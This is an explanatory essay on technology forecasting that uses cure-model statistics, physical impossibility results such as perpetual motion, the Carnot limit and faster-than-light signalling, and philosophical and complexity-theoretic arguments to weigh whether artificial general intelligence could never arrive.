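# Technologies That Never Arrived or Were Once Called Impossible, and What They Suggest About AGI

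## What it means for a technology never to arrive

Technology forecasting means predicting which machines, materials and techniques will exist, and by when. Governments, companies and scientists have done it systematically since the middle of the twentieth century. Some of the technologies they expected arrived on time or early, others arrived decades late, and some still haven't arrived. Experts have also called technologies impossible shortly before somebody built them.

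Some technologies that serious people expected never arrived, and their share may bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) will. AGI means an AI system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the past decade AGI went from far-fetched speculation to something many of the largest AI organisations aim to build within the next ten years. If a third of comparable expectations had come to nothing, a careful forecaster might give AGI a lower probability of arriving. How much lower depends on which expectations are comparable, and on what "came to nothing" means.

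### Dates, and the chance of no date

A technology arrives when it meets a stated test. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster compares with a new one, and a base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. If 30 of the 100 technologies on an old list do not exist today, the base rate of absence is 30%. A forecaster who accepts the list as the reference class for AGI would start from 30% and then adjust for how AGI differs from the technologies on it.

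Never-mass is the probability a forecaster assigns to an event never happening. It is easy to overlook because the usual question, "When will it happen?", assumes that it will. Suppose that at the end of 2021 a reader gave George R. R. Martin's long-awaited novel *The Winds of Winter* a 30% chance of appearing within two years, a 30% chance of appearing in the five years after that, and a 20% chance of appearing later still. Those probabilities add up to 80%. The remaining 20%, the chance that the book never appears, is the reader's never-mass.

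Leaving out the chance that the book never appears makes the median date earlier. If the reader includes that chance and spreads the probability evenly within each period, the book is as likely as not to be out by some time in 2027. If the reader assumes that the book will eventually appear, the median is 2025. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore report different years.

Medical statisticians have a formula for forecasts of this shape. They follow patients for years after treatment, knowing that some will relapse and that others, whom they call cured, never will. *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* (2026) gives the standard version:

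S(t) = (1 − p) + p × Sᵤ(t)

Here S(t) is the chance that the event has not happened by time t, p is the share of people to whom it will eventually happen, and Sᵤ(t) is the chance that one of those people is still waiting at time t. As t increases, Sᵤ(t) falls from 1 towards 0, so S(t) falls from 1 towards 1 − p, the never-mass. For the novel, p is 0.8, so the never-mass is 0.2. S(t) is 0.7 at the end of 2023 and 0.4 at the end of 2028.

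Published forecasts of AGI give only a rough indication of the probability that it will never arrive. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, 1,499 forecasters had answered *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) by early 2025. Their median date was April 2030, and they gave a 1.7% probability to dates after 25 December 2199, the last date the question allowed. That 1.7% includes the possibility that AGI is first built in 2250 as well as the possibility that it is never built.

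A case is censored if the technology or other item has not arrived by the day of counting, so its final outcome is unknown. The novel *The Winds of Winter* was a censored case in December 2021. *FOReCAst dev.jsonl*, a file of old forecasting questions, gives "above_upper_bound" as the answer to when it would come out, which means later than the last date offered, or never. Waiting for any finite time cannot prove that something will never arrive, so every count of technologies that failed to arrive is a count of those that have not arrived so far.

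Doctors can partly get around this problem because they know roughly how long a relapse can take. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) treats observation as long enough when it runs past the latest time at which a susceptible patient could still have the event. If observation stops earlier, late cases look the same as cured ones. For cancer, *A two-sample comparison of mean survival times of uncured sub-populations* (2023) puts the limit at about five to ten years, depending on the type. Nobody has such a figure for inventions, and a single figure would not be enough. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that a period long enough for a whole population may not be long enough for every group within it. For example, forty years is probably ample for a kitchen appliance but may be far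 too short for a new kind of power station.

The medical formula describes proportions in a population, and the *Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* cautions against using it to classify individual patients. A base rate drawn from old forecasts has the same limit. It can give a forecaster a starting probability for AGI, but it cannot settle whether AGI is one of the technologies that never arrive.

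### Five outcomes

A technology can miss its predicted date, be absent so far, or never arrive at all. Popular lists of failed predictions tend to group these cases together, but distinguishing them requires five categories of outcome.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled out by physical law | No amount of money or skill would produce it | Perpetual-motion machine |
| Possible but never built | Known physics allows it, but nobody has made one and nobody is seriously trying | City-sized rotating space station |
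| Built and abandoned | It worked, or nearly did, and its makers gave it up | Concorde, the supersonic airliner |
| Deferred | People still pursue it, and the expected date keeps moving later | Fusion power station |
| Arrived | It met the stated test, whether on time, late or after an expert had declared it impossible | Heavier-than-air aircraft |

We can say that a technology will never arrive, in the strict sense, only if physical law rules it out. A technology that is possible but has never been built is missing because of cost, demand or politics, which can change. It is also hard to distinguish from a deferred technology, because the difference depends on whether anybody is still working on it, and funding comes and goes. Concorde carried paying passengers from 1976 to 2003, but nobody could buy a ticket for a supersonic flight in 2010, so whether supersonic air travel "arrived" depends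 on whether the word means that it was once in service or that it is still available.

An impossibility declaration is a public statement by an expert that a technology cannot be built, either ever or in the foreseeable future. It is a prediction rather than an outcome, and it can be wrong. Physicists correctly dismissed perpetual motion, but some physicists also dismissed aeroplanes, which were later built.

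The outcomes also differ in how strong they are as evidence about AGI. A proof that physics forbids AGI would settle the question. A long list of gadgets that nobody wanted to buy is much weaker evidence, because the idea of AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment, as George Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* in September 2026. A failure rate that combines both kinds of case may reflect causes that have little to do with AGI.

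### Three tests of arrival

Whether a technology has arrived depends on the test. The weakest test is demonstration, which requires only that somebody has built the technology and shown that it works. Practical use is stricter because some people must rely on the technology for its intended purpose. Widespread use requires that it has become ordinary.

A flying car has arrived if one certified prototype is enough, but not if ordinary commuters must use it. Both verdicts are about the same vehicle, so no further fact about its engineering would reconcile them.

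The three tests get progressively harder, and a technology in widespread use has necessarily passed the other two. Checking a list of old forecasts against the demonstration test will therefore never find fewer arrivals than checking it against widespread use, and will usually find more. For the same reason, the probability that a technology never passes a harder test is at least as high as the probability that it never passes an easier one. Once a certified prototype of a flying car exists, the probability that there will never be one is zero, but a reasonable person could still put 50% on commuters never using flying cars. A figure for "the chance that flying cars never arrive" is therefore incomplete unless the forecaster names the test, and forecasters often did not, so whoever scores the forecast decades later has to choose one.

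### Rival definitions of AGI

Whether AGI already exists now depends on which test is used. When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to judge for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, then said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither man specified a definition or a standard of evidence, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

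Seven months earlier, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) had already argued in the *Nature* comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that it does, by the standard of an individual human's flexible competence. According to Johnson's summary for the University of California, they sort the evidence into three ascending tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that leading models had reached the first two, and they did not require the third because hardly any human meets it. They also did not count profitability or perfect reliability as part of intelligence. Musser cites an even earlier claim, a 2023 essay in which Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that that year's language models were already general.

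Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) reached a different verdict in *A Definition of AGI*, using a definition based on psychological testing. It requires an AI to match the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, give each a weight of 10%, and set AGI at 100%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Because AGI requires 100%, a system can't make up for that zero with high marks elsewhere. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 several times, so its score is better evidence of how strict the test is than of the state of AI in late 2026. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition leaves open whether a system must act on its own initiative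 or only answer well when prompted.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, reads this as requiring that an employer would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job. In early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, he found that condition clearly unmet. Hendrycks and colleagues say outright that they are not measuring this. Their score concerns human-level ability, and they do not offer it as a predictor of automation. The difference between the two definitions resembles the one between demonstrating a technology and putting it to practical use. Even OpenAI's definition does not require widespread use, since a system could outperform people at most jobs before many employers had adopted it.

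Some tests have proved easier to pass than their makers expected, and the makers have declined to call the result AGI. ARC Prize, which builds puzzles to compare humans with machines, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts the player in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% when the model could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, though ARC Prize had once guessed that such efficiency would continue to separate people from AI. ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, arguing that the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

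Google (2025) described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, also requires original thought. He has proposed giving a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and seeing whether it can derive Einstein's 1905 papers unaided. In October 2026 he put AGI by that standard two to three years away, according to 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, a Chinese report on his interview with the *Wall Street Journal*. For years he had said five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 he said three to five. With a deferred technology, by contrast, the remaining wait stays the same or grows.

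Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on the test used. In 2026, Metaculus had a median forecast of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" one, which had to pass a more demanding test. The probability that AGI never arrives also depends on the definition. Anybody who accepts the standard of Chen and colleagues should put it at zero, because AGI has already arrived by that standard. AGI could still fail to arrive only under stricter definitions, including the everyday one of a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

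## What the laws of physics rule out

Some results in physics rule out a whole class of devices. They start from premises about how nature behaves and derive that no device with a certain property can exist. Anyone who accepts the premises and the derivation can reject any design said to have that property, including future ones, without examining how it works.

### Perpetual motion

A perpetual-motion machine would keep doing useful work, such as pumping water, without using up any source of energy. The classic design is a wheel with weights that shift as it turns. Jenkins (2013), in *The mechanical career of Councillor Orffyreus, confidence man*, traces the idea to the Indian astronomer Bhāskara II in the twelfth century. In later versions the weights on the falling side hang further from the axle than those on the rising side, and inventors expected the imbalance to keep the wheel turning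 for ever.

John Desaguliers, who ran experiments for the Royal Society in London, explained in the early eighteenth century why no such wheel can work. A wheel driven only by gravity can speed up, or keep turning against friction, only while its centre of mass is falling. After one full turn every weight is back where it started, so the centre of mass is no lower than before. Raising the weights takes as much energy as their fall releases, whatever path they follow, so changing the number of weights or the shape of the arms can't help.

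The argument does need a premise about falling bodies, and physicists of the time still disagreed about it. Willem 's Gravesande, a professor at Leiden, at first measured a body's "force" by its mass times its speed. A body that falls four feet reaches only twice the speed of one that falls one foot, so by his measure it has only twice the force. A weight dropped one foot four times would then yield four units of force, and sending it back up four feet would take only two, leaving two to drive a machine. 's Gravesande later dropped weights into soft clay and wax and measured the dents. Their depth was proportional to the height of the fall, which meant that force grew with the square of the speed. Four one-foot drops therefore yield only enough force to send the weight back up, leaving none to drive a machine. He withdrew his argument for such a machine in 1722.

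By then he had vouched for a wheel built by Johann Bessler, a German inventor who called himself Orffyreus. The wheel was twelve feet across, and a cloth hid its mechanism. In 1717–18 Bessler's patron had it sealed in a room for several weeks, and it was still turning when witnesses broke the seals. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz also recommended Bessler's invention, although he had earlier called gravity-powered perpetual motion absurd. In 1727 Bessler's maid revealed that members of the household had been turning his wheels from the next room. The dents in the clay were better evidence than the sealed room, because nobody could inspect what was driving the wheel.

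Rudolf Clausius put the general laws of thermodynamics together in 1850 (Fowler, *The Laws of Thermodynamics and Limits on Engine Efficiency*). Under the first law, energy, including heat, is conserved, so no machine can produce work from nothing. The first law alone would allow a ship to run its engines on heat drawn from the sea, leaving colder water behind. Under the second law, heat flows by itself only from warm bodies to cooler ones, and no engine working in a cycle can take heat from a single source and turn all of it into work, so such a ship is impossible.

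Both laws rest on experiment and observation, not on logic alone. Museo Galileo's *The end of perpetual motion?* notes that thermodynamics took the impossibility of perpetual motion as an axiom, without proof. Later physicists explained the second law by the statistics of enormous numbers of atoms. On this account, a large violation is not strictly impossible, but it is so improbable that a forecaster can treat the probability as zero.

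The French Academy of Sciences stopped reading such proposals long before Clausius. In May 1775 it voted to examine no more papers on squaring the circle, which means using only ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, writes that the ban also covered perpetual motion, although the minutes she quotes mention only the circle. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the circle since 1686. The paper that prompted the vote came from a valet of the Duke of Orléans. The valet believed that the square root of a number is one eighth of it.

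The Academy's published reasons were mainly practical, though they included some mathematics. Over seventy years, its members had learned that corrections convinced nobody, and a false rumour of a large reward kept people submitting papers. Ferdinand Lindemann did not complete the proof that circle-squaring is impossible until 1882, so in 1775 the Academy was deciding how to spend its time. Later theory supported the decision, and the Academy kept to it. In 1852, Scientific American's *Perpetual Motion* reported that the Academy had told an American consul that it offered no prize for perpetual motion and would not consider any communication about it.

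### The most that a heat engine can do

The second law also sets a number. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot looked for principles that would hold for "all imaginable heat-engines", a phrase that *Carnot engine (intuitive explanation)* quotes. A heat engine takes heat from a hot source, turns part of it into work and releases the rest to something cooler, the sink. The largest share that it can turn into work is

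efficiency = 1 − T_c / T_h

where T_h is the temperature of the source and T_c that of the sink, both in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. With a source at 600 K and a sink at 300 K, the maximum is 1 − 300/600, or 50%. Out of every 1,000 joules of heat, the engine can deliver at most 500 joules of work.

The proof starts by assuming that somebody has built a better engine, which takes in 1,100 joules of heat, delivers 600 joules of work and releases 500 joules to the sink, an efficiency of about 55%. This engine drives an ideal Carnot engine running backwards, as a refrigerator. The refrigerator uses 500 of those 600 joules of work to move 500 joules of heat out of the sink, and delivers 1,000 joules to the source. The sink has gained and lost 500 joules, while the source has lost 1,100 and gained 1,000. The only net effect is to take 100 joules of heat from the source and turn all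 of it into work, which the second law rules out. The proof applies whether the better engine uses steam, gas or a material not yet discovered.

Real engines fall well short of the Carnot limit. OpenStax's *Carnot's Perfect Heat Engine* gives the example of a nuclear power station with water at 573 K and surroundings at 300 K. The limit on its efficiency is 47.6%, and a typical station reaches about 35%.

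The limit covers only devices that turn heat into work. It doesn't apply to a hydrogen fuel cell, which makes electricity directly from a chemical reaction. At room temperature, an ideal fuel cell could convert into electricity about 83% of the energy that burning the hydrogen would release.

### Signals faster than light

The case against faster-than-light signalling has two main premises. One is Einstein's special relativity, under which the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for all observers in steady motion. The other is that an effect cannot come before its cause.

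Suppose that a transmitter on Earth sends a message at four times the speed of light to a star four light-years away. By Earth's clocks it arrives after one year. A spaceship is travelling in the same direction at 80% of the speed of light. Relativity gives the arrival time for its crew:

t′ = γ(t − vx/c²)

Here t is one year, x is four light-years, v is the ship's speed, c is the speed of light, and γ, a factor that depends on the ship's speed, is 5/3. If both sets of clocks read zero when Earth sends the message, t′ is about −3.7 years, which means that by the crew's clocks the message arrives about 3.7 years before Earth sends it.

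This is strange, but it becomes a contradiction only if the crew reply. If the ship is passing the star when the message arrives, and the crew reply with an identical transmitter, their reply reaches Earth 21 months before the message was sent. Someone on Earth could then read the reply and decide not to send the message, in which case the crew would have had nothing to reply to.

The derivation applies to any carrier of a message, known or unknown. A physicist could avoid its conclusion only by rejecting a premise, for example by supposing that one particular state of motion is special. Experiments have so far given no reason to do so.

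Quantum entanglement links measurements on particles however far apart they are, but it can't send messages faster than light either. The person at each end sees random results, and their frequencies stay the same whatever the other person does. The two can detect the link only by comparing their records through ordinary communication. Physicists sometimes build theories on such prohibitions. In *Theories of Physics and Impossibilities*, Rosinger cites a result that characterises quantum mechanics by three impossibilities concerning information.

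### Limits that new devices got round

In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe worked out the smallest detail that a light microscope can resolve:

d = λ / (2 NA)

λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For green light of 550 nanometres and a very good lens with an NA of 1.4, d is about 200 nanometres. Two points closer together than that blur into one. Most viruses are smaller, as is much of the machinery inside a cell.

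Biologists now routinely see finer detail with visible light and ordinary lenses, and Abbe's formula is still correct. It applies when all the points in the specimen shine at once, so that the lens alone has to separate them. In 1994 Stefan Hell and Jan Wichmann proposed a microscope for which that premise would not hold. One laser makes the fluorescent molecules in a small spot glow, and a second, ring-shaped beam switches off those around the edge. The light still makes a wide blur on the detector, but the operator knows that it came from the centre of the ring. The width of the glowing centre is roughly

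d = λ / (2 NA √(1 + I/Iₛ))

where I is the intensity of the ring-shaped beam and Iₛ is a constant that depends on the dye. When I is 99 times Iₛ, the square root is 10, and 200 nanometres becomes 20.

Eric Betzig and his colleagues avoided the same premise differently in 2006. They switched on a few molecules at a time, so that each blur came from a single molecule, and calculated the centre of each blur. The error in that calculation shrinks with the square root of the number of photons the detector collects, so 400 photons from a blur that spreads about 100 nanometres around its centre are enough to locate the molecule to within about 5 nanometres. Betzig, Hell and William Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

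Alchemists failed to turn lead into gold because chemical reactions only rearrange the outer electrons of atoms. Whether an atom is lead or gold depends on the number of protons in its nucleus, which chemical reactions don't change. In the twentieth century, physicists learned to change the nucleus. *Alchemy by pure light* (Jowett, 2025) reports that the Harvard cyclotron produced gold in 1940, when fast neutrons struck a mercury target. Another accelerator, at the European laboratory CERN, turned lead into gold between 2002 and 2004, according to Gibney (2025).

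In May 2025, CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* reported measuring the same change, produced by a new route. Lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider pass each other at almost the speed of light without touching, and their intense electric fields act like a burst of light that can knock out protons. Lead has 82 protons and gold has 79, so a lead nucleus that loses three becomes gold. Between 2015 and 2018, the collider's four main experiments made about 86 billion gold nuclei, with a total mass of 29 trillionths of a gram. At the ALICE experiment's peak rate of about 89,000 nuclei a second, making one gram would take roughly a billion years.

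Most of this gold is also radioactive, and Jowett says it lasts tens of milliseconds at most before hitting the equipment. The purified lead that CERN starts with costs more by weight than gold. Transmutation has therefore arrived in the sense that it has been demonstrated, but not as a way to get rich. The Wigner Research Centre for Physics in Hungary considers it far too expensive for industry. That judgment depends on the cost of energy and equipment, unlike the old chemical limit.

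### Physical bars and engineering judgments

A physical bar applies to every possible device of a stated kind, whereas an engineering judgment covers only the methods that people know or can afford. The nuclear power station above is subject to both. The physical bar is that no engine running between 573 K and 300 K can exceed 47.6% efficiency. According to OpenStax, hotter water is possible in theory but impractical with the materials in the reactor, so the 573 K figure is an engineering judgment. Power stations that burn coal, oil or gas have hotter boilers and reach about 42% efficiency.

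In *At the Frontier of Knowledge*, Hossenfelder (2010) treats a proof of impossibility as only one of three reasons for doubting that progress in physics can continue. Such a proof also depends on its assumptions. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (2023) objects to treating these assumptions as sacrosanct and compares them to dials that a researcher can turn.

Physicists have misjudged what their own proofs rule out. For decades many of them believed that theorems had excluded hidden variables, deeper facts that would fix the outcome of every quantum measurement. According to *Against the No-Go Philosophy of Quantum Mechanics* (2013), John Bell explained in the 1960s why those theorems fell far short of showing this. He also proved a narrower theorem that excludes only local hidden variables, which involve no influence faster than light. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) reports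 that his approach has since led to a family of impossibility results.

An argument that a device is impossible therefore applies only if the device satisfies all of the argument's premises. The same is true of claimed proofs that general AI is impossible.

### How many forecast technologies are forbidden

Physics rules out very few of the technologies that experts have seriously forecast. Scientists and engineers make up most forecasting panels, and they tend to exclude anything that would break a known law. Some doubtful items get through, such as gravity control and telepathy in a 1964 survey, but even these are hard to classify as possible or impossible. Telepathy, for example, has no support in physics if it means thoughts traveling without a physical carrier, but no law prevents two people from exchanging messages through radio-linked brain implants.

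As a rough estimate, the laws of physics strictly rule out one or two in a hundred serious forecasts, and more than five would be surprising. If 30 technologies on a list of 100 don't exist today, physical law probably explains the absence of only one or two.

Popular lists of impossible inventions give a higher share of ideas ruled out by physics, partly because their writers choose striking ideas from fiction and partly because they count anything unbuilt as impossible. Michio Kaku was more careful in *Physics of the Impossible* (2008). Of the fifteen ideas he discussed, many of them from science fiction, he judged that only two, perpetual motion and precognition, break known physical laws. That is still 13%, several times the likely share among expert forecasts.

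Lists of famous mistakes make scientists' rejections look less reliable than they were. They include the scientists who dismissed aeroplanes but leave out the hundreds of worthless papers that the French Academy rejected. A respectable forecast can also contain a claim that physics rules out. For example, a panel might predict generators that turn 40% of the heat in boiling water into electricity, with the surroundings at 20°C. The prediction would look like ordinary engineering, but the Carnot limit, the maximum possible efficiency between those temperatures, is 21%.

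## Arguments that general AI is impossible in principle

Perpetual motion would break known physical laws, but nobody has shown that AGI would. Some philosophers and scientists have used logic, mathematics and computer science to argue that machines cannot match human intelligence, or that people could never feasibly build machines that do. If one of these arguments is sound, AGI may belong in the same category as perpetual motion, and the failure rates of other technologies hardly matter to its prospects.

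### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which concerns formal systems. A formal system consists of fixed starting assumptions and fixed rules for deriving statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system that can do a moderate amount of arithmetic, there is at least one true arithmetical statement the system cannot prove.

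For any such system S, Gödel constructed a statement that amounts to "S cannot prove this statement". If S proved it, S could also prove that this proof exists, which contradicts the statement, so S would be inconsistent. If S is consistent, then, it cannot prove the statement, which means the statement is true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, applied this result to people. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic has a limited number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so somebody could write it out as a formal system. If it is consistent, there is a Gödel statement it can never produce. A person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the statement is true. Lucas concluded that no machine is a complete model of the mind. An engineer could add the missing statement to the machine's assumptions, but that would make it a different machine with its own Gödel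 statement.

The weak step in Lucas's argument is the claim that the person can see that the statement is true. Gödel's theorem shows only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that conditional as well as a person can. To go further, the person must know that the system is consistent. If the system fully describes that person's own reasoning, the person must know that their own reasoning is consistent, and nobody knows that. Gödel's second theorem strengthens this objection, because it shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are machines, the same would be true of them.

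People may be inconsistent. Nobody refuted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem until 1890. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* takes this example from the computer scientist Drew McDermott. Lucas replied that people drop their contradictions when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything, since in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. But a person could hold contradictory beliefs for a lifetime without noticing. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also argued in 1967 that a formal description of human reasoning might be too complicated for anyone to work out its Gödel statement.

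The physicist Roger Penrose tried to repair the argument in 1994. He supposed that a system F captures all of his reasoning, and defined F′ as F plus the assumption that he is F. He claimed to know that his reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, so he would also know that F′ is sound and that its Gödel statement is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, even though by assumption it contains everything he can work out. Penrose inferred from this contradiction that no such F exists. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that the main weakness is the claim that Penrose knows his own reasoning to be sound, which is even harder to establish than consistency. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, concludes that the theorems alone do not show that the mind is more than a machine. Gödel himself concluded more cautiously in 1951 that either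 the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that nobody can ever solve.

Even if Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem were sound, it would not rule out AGI in the everyday sense. Lucas wrote in 1990 that he was claiming only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect. A computer could run a laboratory or write a legal brief even if it could not prove one particular statement about itself.

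### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith (2019) argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can reproduce that behavior, and that AGI is impossible without it. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) extend the argument to human intelligence as a whole in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, first published in 2022. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called the book's argument perhaps the strongest ever made against strong AI.

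The argument is that computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce human intelligence only if somebody has an adequate model of the system that produces it. That system is a human being in natural and social surroundings. It is "complex" in a technical sense: its parts and their interactions keep changing, energy flows through it, and small differences in its starting state can have large effects. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so on this argument no program can match human intelligence.

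Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base their argument mainly on the non-ergodicity of complex systems. In an ergodic process, following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each round multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round. Yet a player who wins once and loses once goes from $100 to $150 to $90, a loss of about 5% a round. In the long run, almost everyone is ruined while a few people become enormously rich.

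Machine learning also relies on the future resembling the past. Developers train a program on examples and use its error rate on examples to estimate how often it will go wrong later. The estimate is reliable only if later cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same situations in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps producing situations from outside that distribution, so excellent results in training don't guarantee good performance afterwards.

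However, the lack of a guarantee that a model will work does not prove that it will fail. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet anyone can model it with a pocket calculator. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, but say that real complex systems lack the gamble's regularity. They therefore still need to show that no model of a complex system could be good enough.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, finds no such proof in the book. He distinguishes the claim that no mathematical methods for modelling complex systems are known from the claim that none can exist. The book asserts the second but supports only the first. Its example of this kind of impossibility is the halting problem: no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rapaport points out that this result has a proof, while the book's claim does not. He adds that the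 complex-systems specialists it cites describe such systems as algorithmic. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022), Smith said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus, and that "We are not holding our breath." This is a forecast about mathematicians, and the history of mathematics gives little reason to be certain of it.

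AGI may not need such a model anyway. In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, Simon (2024) grants for the sake of argument that some systems can't be adequately modeled, and asks how people cope with them. Nobody can predict whether it will be raining on a particular street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so a sensible person packs both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People get by with rules of thumb, which computers can follow too. Simon also distinguishes copying one brain from producing the same general kind of intelligence. A computer can generate a realistic hurricane, even though a forecaster can't say exactly which houses a real one will hit. Similarly, a program might reason as well as people do without predicting what any particular person will decide.

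In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the evidence from benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, which examined 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved. The auditors found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, and also found that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faulty tests do not prove AGI impossible, but they predict that machines will fail on material absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against that prediction, though weaker evidence than success in the open-ended world would be.

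### Learning human behaviour from examples

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that engineers cannot feasibly produce human-like thinking by machine learning.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has better conditions than any real laboratory. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

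Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation described in n binary digits, and A(s) is what the program A does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. Random guessing succeeds at the rate |Bₛ| / |B|. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and A has to beat 5% by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations become more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program.

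Van Rooij and colleagues' result, which they call the Ingenia Theorem, is that the task is intractable, meaning that the time it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. If the time doubled each time n rose by 1, for example, a task that took about 1,000 steps at n = 10 would take about 10³⁰ at n = 100. Like most results of this type, the theorem relies on a conjecture that nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

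The proof starts from a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string of digits with a 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts the 0 or 1 perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing, and the solver must say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this puzzle is intractable. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could run it on the puzzle's examples, test the resulting program on new ones, and repeat this several times. If the best program beat guessing, the first case would hold, and otherwise the second. Ingenia's method would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method exists.

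*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this proof. D is introduced as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, including ones that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on some distribution, but not that every such method fails on human behaviour. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, a person playing chess nearly always makes legal moves.

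Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of images. The proof's steps apply unchanged and lead to the conclusion that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

A repaired proof would need to define human-like behaviour mathematically and account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that make a learning method better at some patterns than others. One possible repair relies on people's ability to carry out algorithms, such as encryption, whose outputs a learner cannot predict. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and the learner's task becomes easier if the training data include their written steps. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human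 behaviour is learnable, and the question remains open.

Even without the gap, the theorem would be limited because it concerns imitating people, and a system could do people's intellectual work in a quite different way. Van Rooij and colleagues also direct their claim at companies that call AGI inevitable and at AI built in the short run, by which they mean the next few decades or so.

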